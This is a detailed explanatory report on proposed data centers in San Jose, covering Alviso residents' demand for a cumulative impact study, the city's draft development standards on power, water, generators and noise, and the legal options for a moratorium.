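Avoiding PFAS could also conflict with climate goals, because many of the newest low-warming refrigerants are PFAS under the broad definition. In 2021, Microsoft was urged in comments on its project to use refrigerants with the lowest possible effect on global warming. Ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide are low-warming and are not PFAS, but ammonia is toxic, propane is highly flammable and carbon dioxide needs very high pressure. Developers would have to manage those hazards next to homes and offices.

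## Alviso and the demand for a cumulative impact study

Public agencies have mostly estimated the pollution, noise and water use of San Jose's data centers one site at a time. In Alviso, where developers plan several very large sites close together, residents want one study of the combined effects. Deborah York, who lives there, told The Santa Clara that the city should add up the projects' effects because "that's how we experience the collision".

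### The neighborhood

Alviso is a community beside the salt marshes at the southern tip of the bay. Percentages in Statistical Atlas' *Race and Ethnicity in Alviso, San Jose, California (Neighborhood)* imply a population of about 2,000, of whom half were Hispanic, a quarter Asian and a fifth white. The median household earned about $78,000, 14% less than in San Jose as a whole, according to Statistical Atlas' *Household Income in Alviso, San Jose, California (Neighborhood)*. The figures from both sources are undated and probably several years old.

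Hannah C (2026) wrote in a public comment to the state that Alviso has the lowest elevation in the city and that many residents remember evacuating from floods. Lang (2026), who has worked with a residents' climate group there, also cited freeway emissions from Highway 237, industrial contamination and lead in the soil. Neither comment includes measurements.

Alviso is close to a lot of industry. The regional wastewater plant and the land around it cover 2,680 acres, and the Los Esteros Energy Center, a gas power plant, stands beside them. Newby Island Landfill has room for waste until 2041. The regional water board ordered the city to clean up 23 disused lagoons of sewage solids at the wastewater plant, according to CEQAnet's *San José / Santa Clara Water Pollution Control Plan Plant Master Plan* (2020). The city also wants to build six new digesters there, which are tanks that break down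 sewage solids, and began the environmental review in October 2025, according to the City of San José's *Additional Digester Facilities Upgrades Project* page.

The same area is rich in wildlife. Microsoft's site is less than two miles from the Don Edwards San Francisco Bay National Wildlife Refuge, and Coyote Creek, a likely route for animals, runs along the site's eastern side. The California Energy Commission's *San Jose Data Center Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2021) lists the salt marsh harvest mouse and Ridgway's rail, a marsh bird, among the protected species within six miles. The wastewater plant's sludge beds also attract shorebirds.

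### The state's pollution score

California compares neighborhoods with CalEnviroScreen, a tool from the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA). It multiplies a pollution score by a score for residents' vulnerability (OEHHA, 2026), giving a result from 0 to 100. State agencies use the results to help decide which communities get funding.

OEHHA released CalEnviroScreen 5.0 on 1 July 2026. Hannah C and Lang had asked the agency to revise Alviso's draft score, which they considered too low. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) lists Alviso among the Bay Area communities with disputed scores but does not give its score.

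A neighborhood's score can fall even when its pollution stays the same. A neighborhood with 8 out of 10 for pollution and 6 out of 10 for vulnerability has an overall score of 48, the product of the two. If wealthier people move in and vulnerability drops to 4, the overall score falls to 32. OEHHA staff thought similar population changes might explain lower vulnerability scores across the Bay Area. They also wrote that a community with serious local problems can still score low, and that agencies need more detailed local data in regions like this one. Their advice supports the residents' case for a local study, although it wasn't about data centers.

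### What developers plan to build

| Project | Maximum load | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1657 Alviso-Milpitas Road | 99 MW | Approved in April 2025, under construction |
| Google, 5087 Disk Drive | 250 MW | Under city review in July 2026 |
| Prologis, four data centers beside the wastewater plant | 396 MW | In exclusive negotiations with the city |
| Prologis, four factory buildings on the same land | 100 MW | In exclusive negotiations with the city |
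| **Total** | **845 MW** | |

A study of Alviso would have to include Google's project, whatever the city calls it, because the project's power lines and cooling equipment will affect the area.

### How the city chose Prologis

The 159 acres that Prologis hopes to lease belong to the San José-Santa Clara Regional Wastewater Facility. The facility bought the land around 1998 to keep incompatible neighbors away from the plant, according to Construction Owners' *San Jose Picks Prologis for 400MW Data Center Campus* (2025). Because of the smell, the city ruled out homes, hotels, schools, hospitals and churches there. Data centers are an obvious candidate for the site, especially with a substation and recycled water nearby.

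San Jose asked developers for their qualifications in May 2025 and had three finalists, according to GovTech's *San Jose Eyes $30M Windfall From Proposed AI and Manufacturing Campus*. Trammell Crow's subsidiary wanted to build mainly warehouses. Catellus and Deca proposed 3 million square feet of flexible space, which could include data centers, and shops near the highway. Prologis proposed data centers and advanced manufacturing, and Mayor Matt Mahan called its plan "the highest and best use of all the proposals".

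City staff preferred Prologis partly because it had a clear plan for using the first 250 MW of power and a lease that limited the wastewater facility's risk, according to San Jose Inside's *Prologis Inc. Wins Bid for Big Economic Development Project in South Bay*. The city expects the campus to bring in about $30 million a year and 6,000 jobs. In November 2025 the council agreed to negotiate only with Prologis. Staff recommended Catellus and Deca as the backup.

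The council has not approved construction. The project still needs an environmental review and more public hearings, and the councils of both San Jose and Santa Clara must approve the final lease. Prologis hopes to build in 2028 and 2029 and open in 2030.

San Jose would help decide the project's lease, collect taxes from the campus and also judge its environmental effects. Residents therefore have good reason to want someone outside City Hall to carry out, or at least check, a cumulative impact study.

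### Testing the 1.2 gigawatt figure

York asked for a cumulative study "before you add 1.2 gigawatts" (1,200 MW). The data centers and Google's project total 745 MW. Adding the Prologis factories brings the total to 845 MW, which leaves 355 MW of York's figure unexplained.

York may have meant a larger area. Adding Microsoft's Orchard Parkway project and STACK's approved site, farther south in North San Jose, would raise the total to about 1,034 MW. The proposed data center on West Trimble has no published load, but if it were another 99 MW site, the total would reach 1,133 MW, close to York's figure. All three sites are outside Alviso, however.

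The missing power could also belong to projects that are newer or not yet public. Four data centers joined the city's review list after July. They would more than fill the gap if each drew 99 MW and all were in Alviso, but they could also be Prologis's four buildings, which are already in the total. The Sierra Club's local chapter complained in *San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments* (2026) that the city had not disclosed details of most of the 34 projects in its pipeline. Without those details, nobody outside the city can confirm or rule out the 1.2 GW figure.

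The safer figure for Alviso alone is 845 MW, though much of that is also uncertain. Only Microsoft's 99 MW has city approval. PG&E has promised 250 MW for the first phase on the Prologis land, about half of what the full campus would need.

York's argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Even 845 MW is about 85% of what all of San Jose draws now, and most of it would go to sites the city has not yet approved.

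### What CEQA already requires

CEQA requires agencies to consider whether a project's effects, even if small, become significant in combination with those of past, current and probable future projects. The law's term for such effects is "cumulatively considerable".

To study cumulative impacts, an agency can add up the effects of a list of projects or rely on projections from an existing plan or environmental report. For Microsoft's data center, commission staff used projections from the 2011 environmental report on San Jose's general plan, which guides growth across the city, and from a 2016 addendum. Those documents had already found unavoidable, harmful cumulative effects on habitats, farmland, traffic, noise and the balance between jobs and housing. Staff concluded that Microsoft would add too little to matter or would be able to offset its share.

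Nitrogen pollution is one example of a cumulative impact. Nitrogen from exhaust settles on the ground and fertilizes weeds, which crowd out native plants. The California Energy Commission found that Microsoft's contribution would be significant when added to other sources, and proposed a one-time fee of $1,642.86 for the project's new vehicle trips. The fee comes from a regional habitat plan that does not cover generators, so staff modeled those separately. They predicted that the generators would deposit 0.1 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year in western snowy plover habitat, well below the level that causes harm.

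That is reassuring for one site, but the draft dates from December 2021, before Google or Prologis had announced anything in Alviso. The city also finished its addendum for Microsoft before either project became public, and the reports it plans to use for Google are even older. Residents could argue that two large new projects nearby warrant a new report.

The draft on Microsoft also contains a mistake in its discussion of cumulative air pollution. Commission staff cited the "very high reliability of the Silicon Valley Power system" as a reason not to expect long generator use, but that utility serves Santa Clara, and Microsoft's site will get its power from PG&E.

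### How small effects can add up

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that traffic and industry already give people at one home an added cancer risk of 72 in a million, and four developers propose data centers nearby. Each data center could meet the Air District's actual limit of 10 in a million for a single project, but the four together could still push the total risk above its limit of 100 in a million for all local sources.

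| Project | Risk from this project | With existing sources | With existing sources and all four projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 80 | 102 |
| B | 9 | 81 | 102 |
| C | 7 | 79 | 102 |
| D | 6 | 78 | 102 |

Each project adds less than 10, and none would bring the total above 100 if the reviewer counted only what is already there. Together, the four projects bring it to 102. A reviewer who followed CEQA and knew about all four plans would see this while reviewing Project A. If reviewers instead counted each project only after its approval, the total would not pass 100 until Project D, which adds the least.

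The method can also miss distant sources, because the Air District's test covers only those within 1,000 feet. At Great Oaks, the wind put the highest estimated risk at a home about 2,400 feet from the site. A home in Alviso could likewise receive exhaust from several data centers that are all too far away to count in the test.

However, a study might well find that routine generator testing is a minor problem in Alviso, even after adding up every site. The highest estimated risk from generators at any home near Great Oaks was about 3 in a million. Four sites like that would add at most 12 in a million at one home, and only if that home were the worst affected by all four. Microsoft's gas engines should add even less soot.

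### What the study could measure

Residents have asked for a study of health and environmental risks but have described it only in broad terms. York wants the city to bring in "a group of scientists". Angelina Cayabyab, the former Air District employee, told San José Spotlight that the city should study the combined effects of development in places like Alviso that already have a lot of industry.

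The most useful part of a cumulative impact study would probably be a model of a shared power failure. Microsoft's site will connect to PG&E's Los Esteros substation, and PG&E plans to supply Prologis from there too. A failure there could start hundreds of generators at both sites at once. Commission staff modeled all of Microsoft's engines running together and found no violation of air quality standards, but they had no neighboring data centers to include.

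A good study would also cover:

- **Everyday air pollution:** soot and nitrogen oxides from generator tests, together with pollution from the highway, landfill and power plant.
- **Noise:** the combined hum at homes and in the wildlife refuge at night. Four equally loud sites at the same distance produce about 6 dB more than one, so each could meet a noise limit that the group exceeds.
- **Water:** demand for recycled water on the hottest days. At Microsoft's rate, all 845 MW would use about 3,600 acre-feet a year, or 23% of the recycled water that the plant produced in 2021.
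- **Land and wildlife:** nitrogen, lighting and the loss of open ground where burrowing owls feed.
- **Flooding:** runoff from new roofs and pavement, and whether construction traffic could block evacuation routes.

Researchers would need to start by measuring current noise and air quality. They should do this before Microsoft's data center opens, since it will be much harder afterward to tell how much the center has affected them.

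### Who could do it, and how long it would take

The city could prepare a program environmental impact report, a type of CEQA study that covers a group of related projects and that later reviews could build on. The report would carry the most legal weight, but the city would be studying land it hopes to lease. An outside panel could check the work, or a university could do a separate study with no formal role in approvals.

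The Air District would be well suited to do the air pollution part of the study. Under the thresholds the commission applied to Microsoft, a project can comply with an approved "community risk reduction plan" instead of meeting the usual numerical limits. A plan for Alviso could set limits based on the neighborhood's total pollution, and developers would have to take those limits seriously.

Judging by the state's reviews of Great Oaks and Microsoft, a full environmental report would probably take one and a half to three years. A smaller study that combined developers' existing computer models might be ready in six months, but it would include few new measurements and could leave out noise and wildlife.

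Google plans to start construction in January 2027, so even a quick study would come too late to affect its project unless the city delayed approval. Microsoft already has its planning permit. A two-year study that began in early 2027 could be ready before Prologis finished building, and perhaps before it started.

The study's results could also matter most for the Prologis project. Because the public would be the landlord, it could ask for more than CEQA requires. The lease could limit generator testing to certain days, require quieter fans or make Prologis help pay for recycled water pipes that other sites also use. The study would not impose these conditions, so both councils would have to put them in the lease before signing it.

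### Why the city reviews projects one at a time

City officials say the normal process already protects residents. Erica Garaffo of the City Manager's Office said in April that the city would review each proposal "project by project, with opportunities for public comment", San José Spotlight reported. Officials have also rejected a pause in their work with developers because of its effect on the economy, according to San José Spotlight's *Advocates worry San Jose will fast track data centers*.

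Councilmember David Cohen told San José Spotlight that an immediate moratorium could cause major economic disruption for uncertain benefits. He added that the city was already asking developers to do most of what the new standards would require. His office says it has held a listening session just for Alviso and met with many community groups over six months.

These are mainly arguments against stopping approvals, and the city could begin a cumulative study without stopping them. Residents link the study to a halt in approvals because the study would be less useful if the city approved the largest projects before it was finished.

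A better argument for project-level review is that reviewers know a real project's generators, cooling and layout, while a study of all proposals has to guess about buildings that may never exist. Prologis has not said who will use its campus, and its tenants could choose very different equipment. But researchers can account for this uncertainty by modeling a low, middle and high case, as grid planners do.

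San Jose has also studied larger areas, preparing one environmental report for its whole general plan and another for the wastewater plant's master plan. It updates these reports with addenda as projects come up. In San Francisco, residents of Bayview-Hunters Point sit on a steering committee under AB 617, a state law that has air districts work with heavily polluted communities on local monitoring and cleanup plans. That program covers only air, so it would not address Alviso's questions about noise, water or flooding. But it gives residents a formal role in deciding what to study, which many in Alviso say they have not had.

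## The development standards proposed by the city

San Jose's main response to complaints about air, noise and water is a single set of standards for new data centers and large energy-use projects. The council votes on them on 8 December. The standards would apply to each project separately, so they would not replace the combined study that Alviso residents want, but developers would have to agree to more before getting a permit.

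News reports say what subjects the rules cover but give few of the limits. That makes the standards hard to judge. A rule on sound dampeners, for example, can be strict or nearly meaningless depending on how quiet a site has to be.

### From the June direction to the December vote

Mayor Matt Mahan and Councilmembers Peter Ortiz, Domingo Candelas and David Cohen wrote the memo behind the standards. The Rules and Open Government Committee adopted it unanimously on 10 June 2026, with votes from Cohen, Candelas, Rosemary Kamei, Bien Doan and Vice Mayor Pam Foley, according to Local News Matters.

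The committee told the city manager to write uniform standards on energy, water, water quality, air quality, greenhouse gases, backup generators and noise. The standards were to build on existing state and local regulations and include a consistent process for notifying neighbors, according to the City of San José. The committee's direction set no numerical limits.

The memo described the goal as a "flexible framework" for economic growth and responsible development. That wording gives some support to the Sierra Club's early fear that the standards would mainly streamline approvals. Candelas later emphasized protection more, saying the city had to "approach data center development differently".

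In August the same committee advanced proposals to add community benefits and to apply the standards to projects already under review. Public meetings began on 19 August. San Jose Inside's *City of San Jose Invites Residents to Help Regulate Data Center Development* describes working sessions and roundtables with residents, labor, environmental advocates and developers through September. According to Govly's automated summary, *CMO Data Centers and Large Energy Projects* (2026), labor standards, which were not in the June direction, came up at the first meeting.

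A draft was public by mid-October, and residents and advocates told Chu that it did not go far enough to protect their health and the environment. Marcos Espinoza of Alviso in Action said in December that he and co-founder Jose Villa had attended many meetings on the standards but had seen none of their feedback in the text. "They haven't really answered any of them," he told The Santa Clara about their concerns.

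The reported rules only partly support Espinoza's complaint. Residents had asked about chemicals in the sewers and about data centers' water and power use, and by November the draft included sewer monitoring and usage reports. But the reported rules include neither the cumulative study nor the long moratorium that residents demand most often.

The table compares the main requirements in news reports with the rules that already apply.

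| Subject | Reported requirement | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Renewable or carbon-neutral power | State targets of 60% renewable power by 2030 and 100% zero-carbon power by 2045 |
| Cooling | Recycled water or low-water cooling | No drinking water for cooling where recycled water is available and affordable |
| Noise | Sound dampeners | City limit of 55 decibels where an industrial site borders homes |
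| Wastewater | Sewer monitoring | Federal controls on industrial wastewater |
| Water and power use | Regular reports | Estimates before approval, usually in the environmental review |
| Construction | Union labor | No general union requirement for private projects |
| Housing | Fees for affordable housing | A city fee on many new workplaces |

### How binding the rules would be

Linda Hutchins-Knowles of Mothers Out Front told San José Spotlight that the standards "need to be requirements, not hopes". How binding they are will depend on whether the council adopts them as part of the zoning code or as a council policy. Under the zoning code, a developer who could not meet them would need a formal exception to get a permit. A policy would only guide the officials who decide on permits, leaving them more room to make exceptions.

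The Planning Commission reviewed the standards in November. The commission normally reviews changes to the zoning code, which suggests that at least part of the standards would change it. KQED reports that the rules would "mandate" the main measures and set a minimum for future projects.

The city could enforce most of the rules by writing them into each permit as conditions. It could then inspect the site before it opens, fine an owner who breaks a condition or, in a serious case, move to revoke the permit. Inspectors can easily check equipment such as dampeners. Rules about how a site operates, such as where it gets its power each year, require regular records and city staff to review them.

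### Electricity

The city's proposed clean-power rule probably goes well beyond state law. It would require each new site to use clean power, apparently from the start. California's targets apply to utilities and other electricity suppliers, which can meet them on average across all their customers, and the zero-carbon target is almost 20 years away.

How much further the requirement goes depends on its wording. KQED described it as a requirement for carbon-neutral electricity in November and for renewable power in December. Under California's rules, nuclear plants and large dams do not count as renewable, although they emit almost no carbon. A carbon-neutral requirement might also let a data center buy ordinary power and pay for emission cuts elsewhere.

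The period over which a data center must match its electricity use with clean power matters at least as much. If Microsoft's Alviso site drew a steady 77 MW, or 1,848 megawatt-hours a day, and bought exactly that much from a solar farm that runs ten hours a day, it would count as 100% renewable over the year. But during the other 14 hours of each day, it would take about 1,080 megawatt-hours, or 58% of its electricity, from other sources on the grid, often gas plants. A rule that required a match in every hour would force the developer to pay for batteries or for wind and geothermal power as well.

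The city could check compliance fairly easily for customers of San José Clean Energy, which sells a fully renewable plan. A company that bought power from another supplier would have to show the city its contracts or certificates.

Masheika Allgood, a data center and AI ethics researcher, objected in August that "we clearly don't have the power grid" for a boom in AI data centers. A renewable power rule would not solve this problem, because solar electricity needs the same lines and substations as any other kind. The city relies instead on its agreement with PG&E and the new transmission lines.

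### Cooling and water

The cooling rule would change the least for developers near recycled water pipes, because the law already restricts their use of drinking water. Elsewhere, developers can currently use drinking water for evaporative cooling, and the rule would require them to switch to a low-water system.

The three large data centers the city has approved would all meet the proposed "low-water" standard. Equinix and STACK use air cooling, and Microsoft will use recycled water. The research facility at 5853 Rue Ferrari, with evaporative chillers that use drinking water, is the most likely to fail, but whether it would depends on how the city defines "low-water."

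Engineers often compare sites by how many liters of water they use per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Based on estimates in their environmental reviews, Microsoft's site would use about 0.6 liters at full load and Rue Ferrari less than 0.1. Under a limit of 0.1 liters, Rue Ferrari would count as low-water even though it uses drinking water. A separate cap on drinking water for cooling would prevent that, and the water retailer's meter readings would be enough to enforce it.

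The rule could also increase noise for residents near some sites. Developers far from a recycled water pipe would probably choose air cooling, which might be louder, so the city has to coordinate its limits on water and noise.

### Backup generators

The June direction covered backup generators. KQED and Focal News do not mention generators in their short lists of the main rules, but both say there are other rules. Generators are residents' main concern about air quality, so the limits in the final text are worth checking closely.

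San Jose has limited generator use before, through the environmental review of individual projects. For one data center, it capped the combined running time of all the generators at 480 hours in any 12 months. If the owner wanted different generators or more testing, it had to document that nitrogen oxide emissions from testing would stay below an average of 54 pounds a day and below 10 tons a year.

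A uniform standard could make such limits routine, but a cap on hours would suit some sites badly:

| Site | Generators | Average per generator under a 480-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks (Equinix) | 39 | 12.3 hours a year |
| Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 224 | 2.1 hours a year |

Great Oaks could just meet the limit, since the California Energy Commission expected its engines to need no more than 12 hours of testing. Microsoft would have about two hours to test each of its much smaller gas engines, which may be too little to keep them reliable.

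A limit on total emissions is fairer because it treats large and small engines alike. If San Jose required new sites to stay under 10 tons without offsets, its rule would be stricter than the state's requirement for Great Oaks, where Equinix could exceed 10 tons by offsetting the pollution elsewhere. The stricter rule would benefit the people who live nearest the new sites.

### Noise and light

The proposed noise rule reportedly requires sound dampeners, but residents mostly care about how much noise they hear. A developer could install good dampeners on a very loud cooling system and still keep neighbors awake.

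San Jose's zoning code already sets a limit of 55 decibels where an industrial site borders homes. That is 15 decibels above the World Health Organization's nighttime guideline, so a site can comply while producing about 30 times the recommended maximum sound energy. The proposed standards would improve on existing law only if they set a lower limit at night or a separate limit for low-frequency hum.

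Dampeners can still reduce noise. The levels reported after Amazon's fan retrofit in Virginia would meet San Jose's existing limit but not the health guideline. To enforce either standard, the city would need measurements taken after the site opens, preferably on a hot night when the fans run fastest.

The June direction did not cover lighting. Lighting matters most in Alviso, where new sites would be near the wildlife refuge. Without a uniform rule, the city would have to address lighting in each project's permit and environmental review.

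### Sewer monitoring and usage reports

The proposed sewer monitoring is the closest the city has come to meeting Allgood's demand for a study of what data centers discharge. The city operates the regional treatment plant, so it can sample the wastewater and act on the results. The proposal would add routine testing at data centers, whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

The usefulness of the monitoring would depend on which substances it covers. Staff at the treatment plant would learn little about corrosion inhibitors, biocides or PFAS from a flow meter and a salt reading. Monitoring also produces results only after a site opens, while Allgood wants the chemicals studied before the city approves more projects. San Jose could get some of that information now by sampling data centers already running.

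Nobody has a reliable total for the water or power that data centers use in San Jose, and residents have to rely on estimates that developers made years before opening. Regular reports would provide actual figures. Annual reports on Microsoft's site, for example, would show the city whether it uses 423 acre-feet of water and whether it draws closer to 77 MW or 99 MW.

The reports would help residents only if the city published them by site. Companies often treat power use as confidential because competitors can use it to estimate how much computing a company does. The roughly 20 data centers already operating might not have to report, in which case San Jose would still lack a citywide total.

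Angelina Cayabyab, the former Air District employee, wants an AI label for each site. Usage reports are probably more useful, since a company can change what its servers do without changing the building. But a label would be available before the permit hearing, when residents can still influence the decision.

### Union labor

In November Mahan promised "labor standards requiring union labor", according to Focal News' *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers* (2026). This would go well beyond existing California law, which requires contractors on public works to pay set wages but does not generally require private developers to hire union workers.

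The rule could be hard to defend in court if the city applied it to every private project. Federal labor law leaves relations between private employers and unions largely to the two sides, and courts have struck down state and local rules that interfere. Governments have more freedom when they act as a project's owner. In 1993 the US Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require a union agreement for its own cleanup of Boston Harbor.

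San Jose would be in a stronger position to set labor terms on the 159 acres where Prologis wants to build, because the public would be the landlord and could put those terms in the lease. Elsewhere, the city might do better to require apprenticeship training or set wages, or to offer developers something in return for a union agreement.

A union requirement would mostly cover construction, so it would do little for permanent jobs. It would also do nothing about pollution or noise, which may be why Alviso residents have commented on it less than the unions that lobbied on the standards have.

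### Housing fees and other benefits

Developers might pay for public space, affordable housing and clean energy programs, among other things, under the August proposal, San José Spotlight reported. By December, affordable housing fees were among the main rules. San Jose adopted such a fee for many new workplaces in 2020, so the new requirement goes beyond existing law only if data centers would pay more.

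The way the city calculates the fee could matter as much as the rate. Most development fees depend on floor area, but data centers use a lot of power for their size. The table compares two pending projects under two hypothetical fees, one of $5 per square foot and one of $25,000 per megawatt.

| Project | Floor area | Maximum load | Fee by floor area | Fee by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road | 516,000 sq ft | 99 MW | $2.6 million | $2.5 million |
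| Google, 5087 Disk Drive | 482,790 sq ft | 250 MW | $2.4 million | $6.3 million |

If the fee were based on floor area, Google would pay slightly less than the Silver Creek developer despite having two and a half times the electrical capacity. A fee based on power would better reflect the strain on the grid, but it has a weaker connection to housing.

California law requires a reasonable relationship between a development fee and the effects of the project. In a 2024 case from El Dorado County, the US Supreme Court also ruled that fees set by legislation are not automatically exempt from the constitutional limits on permit conditions. Data centers bring in few workers, so they raise the demand for housing less than offices do, and San Jose would need a careful study to justify charging them a high housing fee. The city could reduce the legal risk by negotiating benefits in a development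 agreement, a contract that a developer signs voluntarily in return for something it values, such as stable rules.

Mahan also wants data center operators to contribute to a fund that would lower residents' electricity bills. The council cannot change PG&E's rates, but a city fund could pay for credits or rebates. San Jose has roughly 330,000 households, so $1 million a year would give each one about $3. Saving every household 1% on a $200 monthly bill, or $24 a year, would take almost $8 million a year. That is more than the city expects in taxes from any single large data center, so the fund would need several contributors or would have to focus on low-income customers.

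The mayor's promise of "no subsidies" commits the city and costs developers nothing unless they had hoped for public money. Its meaning also depends on what counts as a subsidy. The city offers developers staff help with permits and grid connections, though PG&E pays for six of the positions.

### Public notice and information

The June direction called for a clear process for notifying and involving residents, based on the city's existing outreach policy. Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda promised in-person meetings and a website showing the location and stage of each current and proposed project, Local News Matters reported. The city now has such a list and updates it monthly.

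Espinoza called the plan "a good step so far" in June but worried that the city was "checking the box". Ellina Yin, who leads the civic engagement nonprofit Dreaming Collaborative, said it was "hard to trust without details". They had some reason for concern, because the July version of the list included a maximum load for only one of the six data centers under review and no cooling method for any of them.

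A wider notice area would be one of the easiest improvements to check. A 500-foot notice area, like the one at Holger Way, would not reach the home most at risk from generator testing at Great Oaks, which is about 2,400 feet away. Extending the radius to 2,400 feet would make the area about 23 times as large and raise mailing costs, but the people most exposed to the exhaust would at least hear about the project.

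### The Planning Commission's change

On 18 November the Planning Commission voted unanimously to recommend the standards. It added what Chu called "one significant recommendation," that the commissioners themselves have the authority to approve projects. At present the Planning Director decides on special use permits, which the city says data centers normally need.

The change would send more decisions to a commission that the city council appoints, at hearings that more residents are likely to follow. Appeals of the commission's permit decisions normally go to the council, so elected officials would also hear more of the appeals.

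The change would not affect every project, since two of the six data centers under review in July were already due to go to the commission. The clearest example of a project that would move to the commission is the one on Silver Creek Valley Road, because it needs a special use permit. The Holger Way project, which the city approved in July, would also have gone to the commission if the change had been in force then.

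An approval in Gilroy shows why residents might care. Gilroy's community development director approved Amazon's 438,000-square-foot data center without review by the planning commission or city council, and the project has since caused significant local concern, according to San Jose Inside. A commission hearing might not have changed the decision, but it would have given opponents a public vote to argue over.

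Developers could reasonably worry that the change would cause delays and make decisions less predictable. It would not make any environmental limit stricter, and commissioners could still approve every project they review. They approved Microsoft's data center in Alviso in 2025. The council has yet to vote on the change.

### Which projects the standards would cover

The standards are for new development, and Focal News reported in November that they would not affect data centers already in operation. Large energy-use projects of 20 MW or more would also have to follow the standards.

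The August proposal would have city staff reassess projects under review once the standards are in place and renegotiate any development agreements that fall short. When San José Spotlight asked how many projects this would affect, city spokesperson Carolina Camarena said the city would "maximize the number", which is not a promise to cover all of them.

California cities can usually apply new development rules to a project until the developer has obtained a building permit and done substantial work in reliance on it. Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, relied on a similar principle in February when a developer threatened to sue over a possible data center ban. Its city attorney replied that the right to change land use policy does not depend on current applications, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026).

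Some projects can be exempt from new standards. A development agreement usually freezes the rules for a project, so San Jose would have to renegotiate those agreements to change their terms. State law also lets qualifying housing projects keep the rules that applied when the developer filed a preliminary application. The three downtown proposals combine data centers with apartments, so some of them may qualify.

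| Project | Maximum load | Status in July 2026 | Would the standards apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks, Trade Zone Boulevard, Alviso-Milpitas Road | 289 MW | Approved | Almost certainly not |
| 5853 Rue Ferrari | 49 MW | Approved | Almost certainly not |
| 300 Holger Way | Not given | Approved | Not to the current permit, but perhaps to a later one for generators |
| Orchard Parkway, Silver Creek Valley Road | 197 MW | Under review | Probably |
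| 350 West Trimble | Not given | Under review | Probably |
| Three downtown projects | Not given | Under review | Probably, unless housing law protects them |
| Google, 5087 Disk Drive | 250 MW | Under review | Probably, as a large energy-use project |
| Prologis, beside the wastewater plant | 496 MW | In negotiations | Yes, if it applies after adoption |

The standards would therefore come too late for about 340 MW of approved projects but could cover more than 940 MW of the proposed load in the table, most of it in Alviso.

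The Holger Way approval weakens one of the city's assurances. In August, officials said that any application filed then was unlikely to be approved before the standards were ready. That was a fair prediction for new applications, but older ones were further along. The city had approved Holger Way on 8 July, four weeks after the committee ordered the standards. Cohen said the city was already asking developers to do most of what the standards would require, which may have made the early approval matter less. However, residents cannot enforce these requests because they are not permit conditions.

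### Whether they are among the strictest anywhere

Mahan told reporters in November that San Jose would set "the highest standards in the country" in every area of community concern, and he has also called the rules "some of the highest, strictest" around, according to KQED.

Some places have stopped new data centers or moved to do so. New York state and Oakley, in the East Bay, had adopted moratoriums by August. Monterey Park's council voted unanimously in February to draft a ballot measure banning data centers. Hayward's council was due to consider a request in September to prohibit new ones through its zoning code, according to the city's *Hayward Council to consider move to ban data centers*. San Jose Inside reported that California cities and other bodies have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June.

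Mahan could answer that a ban is not a development standard, so San Jose should be compared with places that still allow data centers. Tucson, Arizona, is one such place, and its leaders ordered rules for large data centers in August 2025, when the city had little specific guidance for them. The City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) proposes requiring developers to show adequate energy and water supplies, limit emissions from backup power, preserve open space and plant wider or denser landscape buffers. It also proposes requiring environmental review and expanding public notice of hearings.

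San Jose's reported rules go further than Tucson's on clean power, labor and payments to the community. Environmental review is a bigger step for Tucson, since California already requires it. But Tucson's buffers and limits on backup emissions address two of San Jose residents' main complaints, and its supply test would require developers to address Allgood's objection about the grid before approval. Nearby Gilroy already requires large commercial and industrial customers to connect to its recycled water system, while San Jose would let developers choose low-water cooling instead.

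The milder version of Mahan's claim is plausible for the range of subjects San Jose would regulate, but not necessarily for how strict the limits would be. The reported rules support the claim least on noise and generators, where residents most want strict limits.

Some critics reject the standards altogether. Brammer (2026), in *Don't let San Jose's mayor sell out the city*, an opinion piece published the day before the vote, argues that with these standards the city is asking residents to sacrifice their "health, environment and rights". This is an overstatement if the alternative is current law, since the reported rules would generally add duties for developers. The criticism makes more sense when the standards are compared with the moratorium and health study that opponents want first.

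### State bill SB 887 and the pending vote

The June direction also called for the city to support state legislation such as Senate Bill 887. The city said the bill would help local governments build cleaner infrastructure for data centers, including recycled water pipes, cleaner energy and transmission lines, while protecting ratepayers. State help with pipes would make San Jose's cooling rule easier to meet at sites far from the existing network.

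California has since adopted seven laws regulating data centers, according to San Jose Inside, but it is unclear whether SB 887 is one of them. San Jose's standards do not appear to depend on the bill. Mahan justified them in November partly by arguing that neither the state nor the federal government had set standards for the industry. The seven laws weaken that argument, though a city can often add its own land use rules to the state's.

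The council has not yet voted on the standards. KQED reported on 7 December that city leaders were poised to approve them. Councilmembers could also change the text, adopt the Planning Commission's recommendation or send the standards back to staff.

The rules might not take effect immediately after the council approves them. An ordinance in San Jose normally needs a second vote and takes effect 30 days after that, which would mean mid-January 2027 at the earliest. The pause on approvals is due to end with the December vote, so the council would have to take another step to ensure that no project received a permit under the old rules in the weeks between.

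## The three-week pause and the call for a longer moratorium

The council could close that gap with an urgency ordinance, which takes effect as soon as it passes. Oakley, Monterey Park and several other California cities have used such ordinances to halt data centers. Councilmember Pamela Campos has asked San Jose's council for a 45-day moratorium, the longest initial term state law allows. The pause the council adopted on 17 November was probably less formal.

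### How a California city can halt approvals

Section 65858 of the California Government Code lets a city council temporarily ban a land use that may conflict with planning or zoning rules the city is studying. The council can skip the notice and hearings that a zoning change normally needs. Without this power, developers who heard that stricter rules were coming could try to get their permits first.

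The ordinance requires a four-fifths vote of the council and expires after 45 days. The council must also find that there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat.

After a public hearing, another four-fifths vote can extend the halt by 10 months and 15 days, for a total of one year. A second extension can add one more year, after which the halt must end. Ten days before each term runs out, the council must issue a report on what it has done about the problem. Oakley's city attorney, Derek Cole, said that within the two years a city should reach "some resolution of how to deal with the issue", according to GovTech's *Oakley Becomes First Bay Area City to Halt New Data Center Proposals*.

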